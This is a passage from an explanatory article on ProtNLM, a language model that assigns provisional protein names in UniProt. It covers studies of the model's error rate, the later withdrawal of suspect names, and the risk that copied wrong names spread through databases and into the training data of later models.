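Svedberg and colleagues compared ProtNLM's names with their own hand-checked annotations for 3,080 proteins from *V. necatrix*. Up to 121 names, or 4 per cent, seemed wrong for this parasite, including "Phage protein", "Pine wood nematode protein" and "Flagellar FliJ protein". About half of these came from other parasites that live inside cells, and might reflect a real similarity. For those, they recommend adding "-like", as in "oocyst capsule protein-like".

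ProtNLM also suggested a function or domain, with a score above 0.2, for 229 proteins that they couldn't identify, and they added these suggestions to their annotation. Nobody has tested the 229 suggestions in a laboratory, so the comparison doesn't show how many are right.

Another study described in *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* looked at groups of proteins with no known function. ProtNLM's names varied more within these groups than within well-understood ones, as one would expect if the names were guesses. A newer version of ProtNLM changed many of the suspect names back to "uncharacterized". By the first release of 2024, the number of ProtNLM names in UniProt had fallen from 49 million to about 29 million, according to slides by Cathy Wu of the UniProt team.

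The same slides describe plans to have ProtNLM also predict functions and EC numbers, and to compare the predictions with other annotations in the entry and with similar sequences. In November 2024, Bateman and colleagues reported that UniProt was still discussing such an extension with Google. UniProt's curators were also testing whether language models could write first summaries of papers for unreviewed entries, and exploring whether models could draft annotations for the papers' authors to review.

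### Whether a provisional name is better than none

EMBL-EBI points out that a name is the first thing people look for when they search for a protein. Even a doubtful name can suggest an experiment, unlike the label "uncharacterized protein". If nine in ten provisional names are right, a laboratory that tests ten proteins will waste about one experiment.

The same error rate is much more harmful when software copies the names. Suppose a database has 1,000 provisional names, 100 of them wrong, and a program copies each name to 100 similar proteins. The database then has 10,000 new wrong entries, and a later model may learn from them.

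Names from UniProt also end up in other databases. MaizeGDB, a database for maize researchers, offers files of ProtNLM's names for maize genes. The filenames mention ProtNLM, so a careful user can tell where the annotations came from. But someone who merges a file into a larger table can easily lose that information, and a copied name doesn't change when UniProt withdraws the original.

Provisional names seem worth having as long as they stay clearly marked and the database can withdraw them. They should not be used to grade a language model's answers or to copy a function to other proteins. UniProt's transfer rules are similarly meant to start from annotations that experiments have verified.

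A biologist who finds a ProtNLM name in an entry should treat it like a chatbot's answer and check it in the same way.
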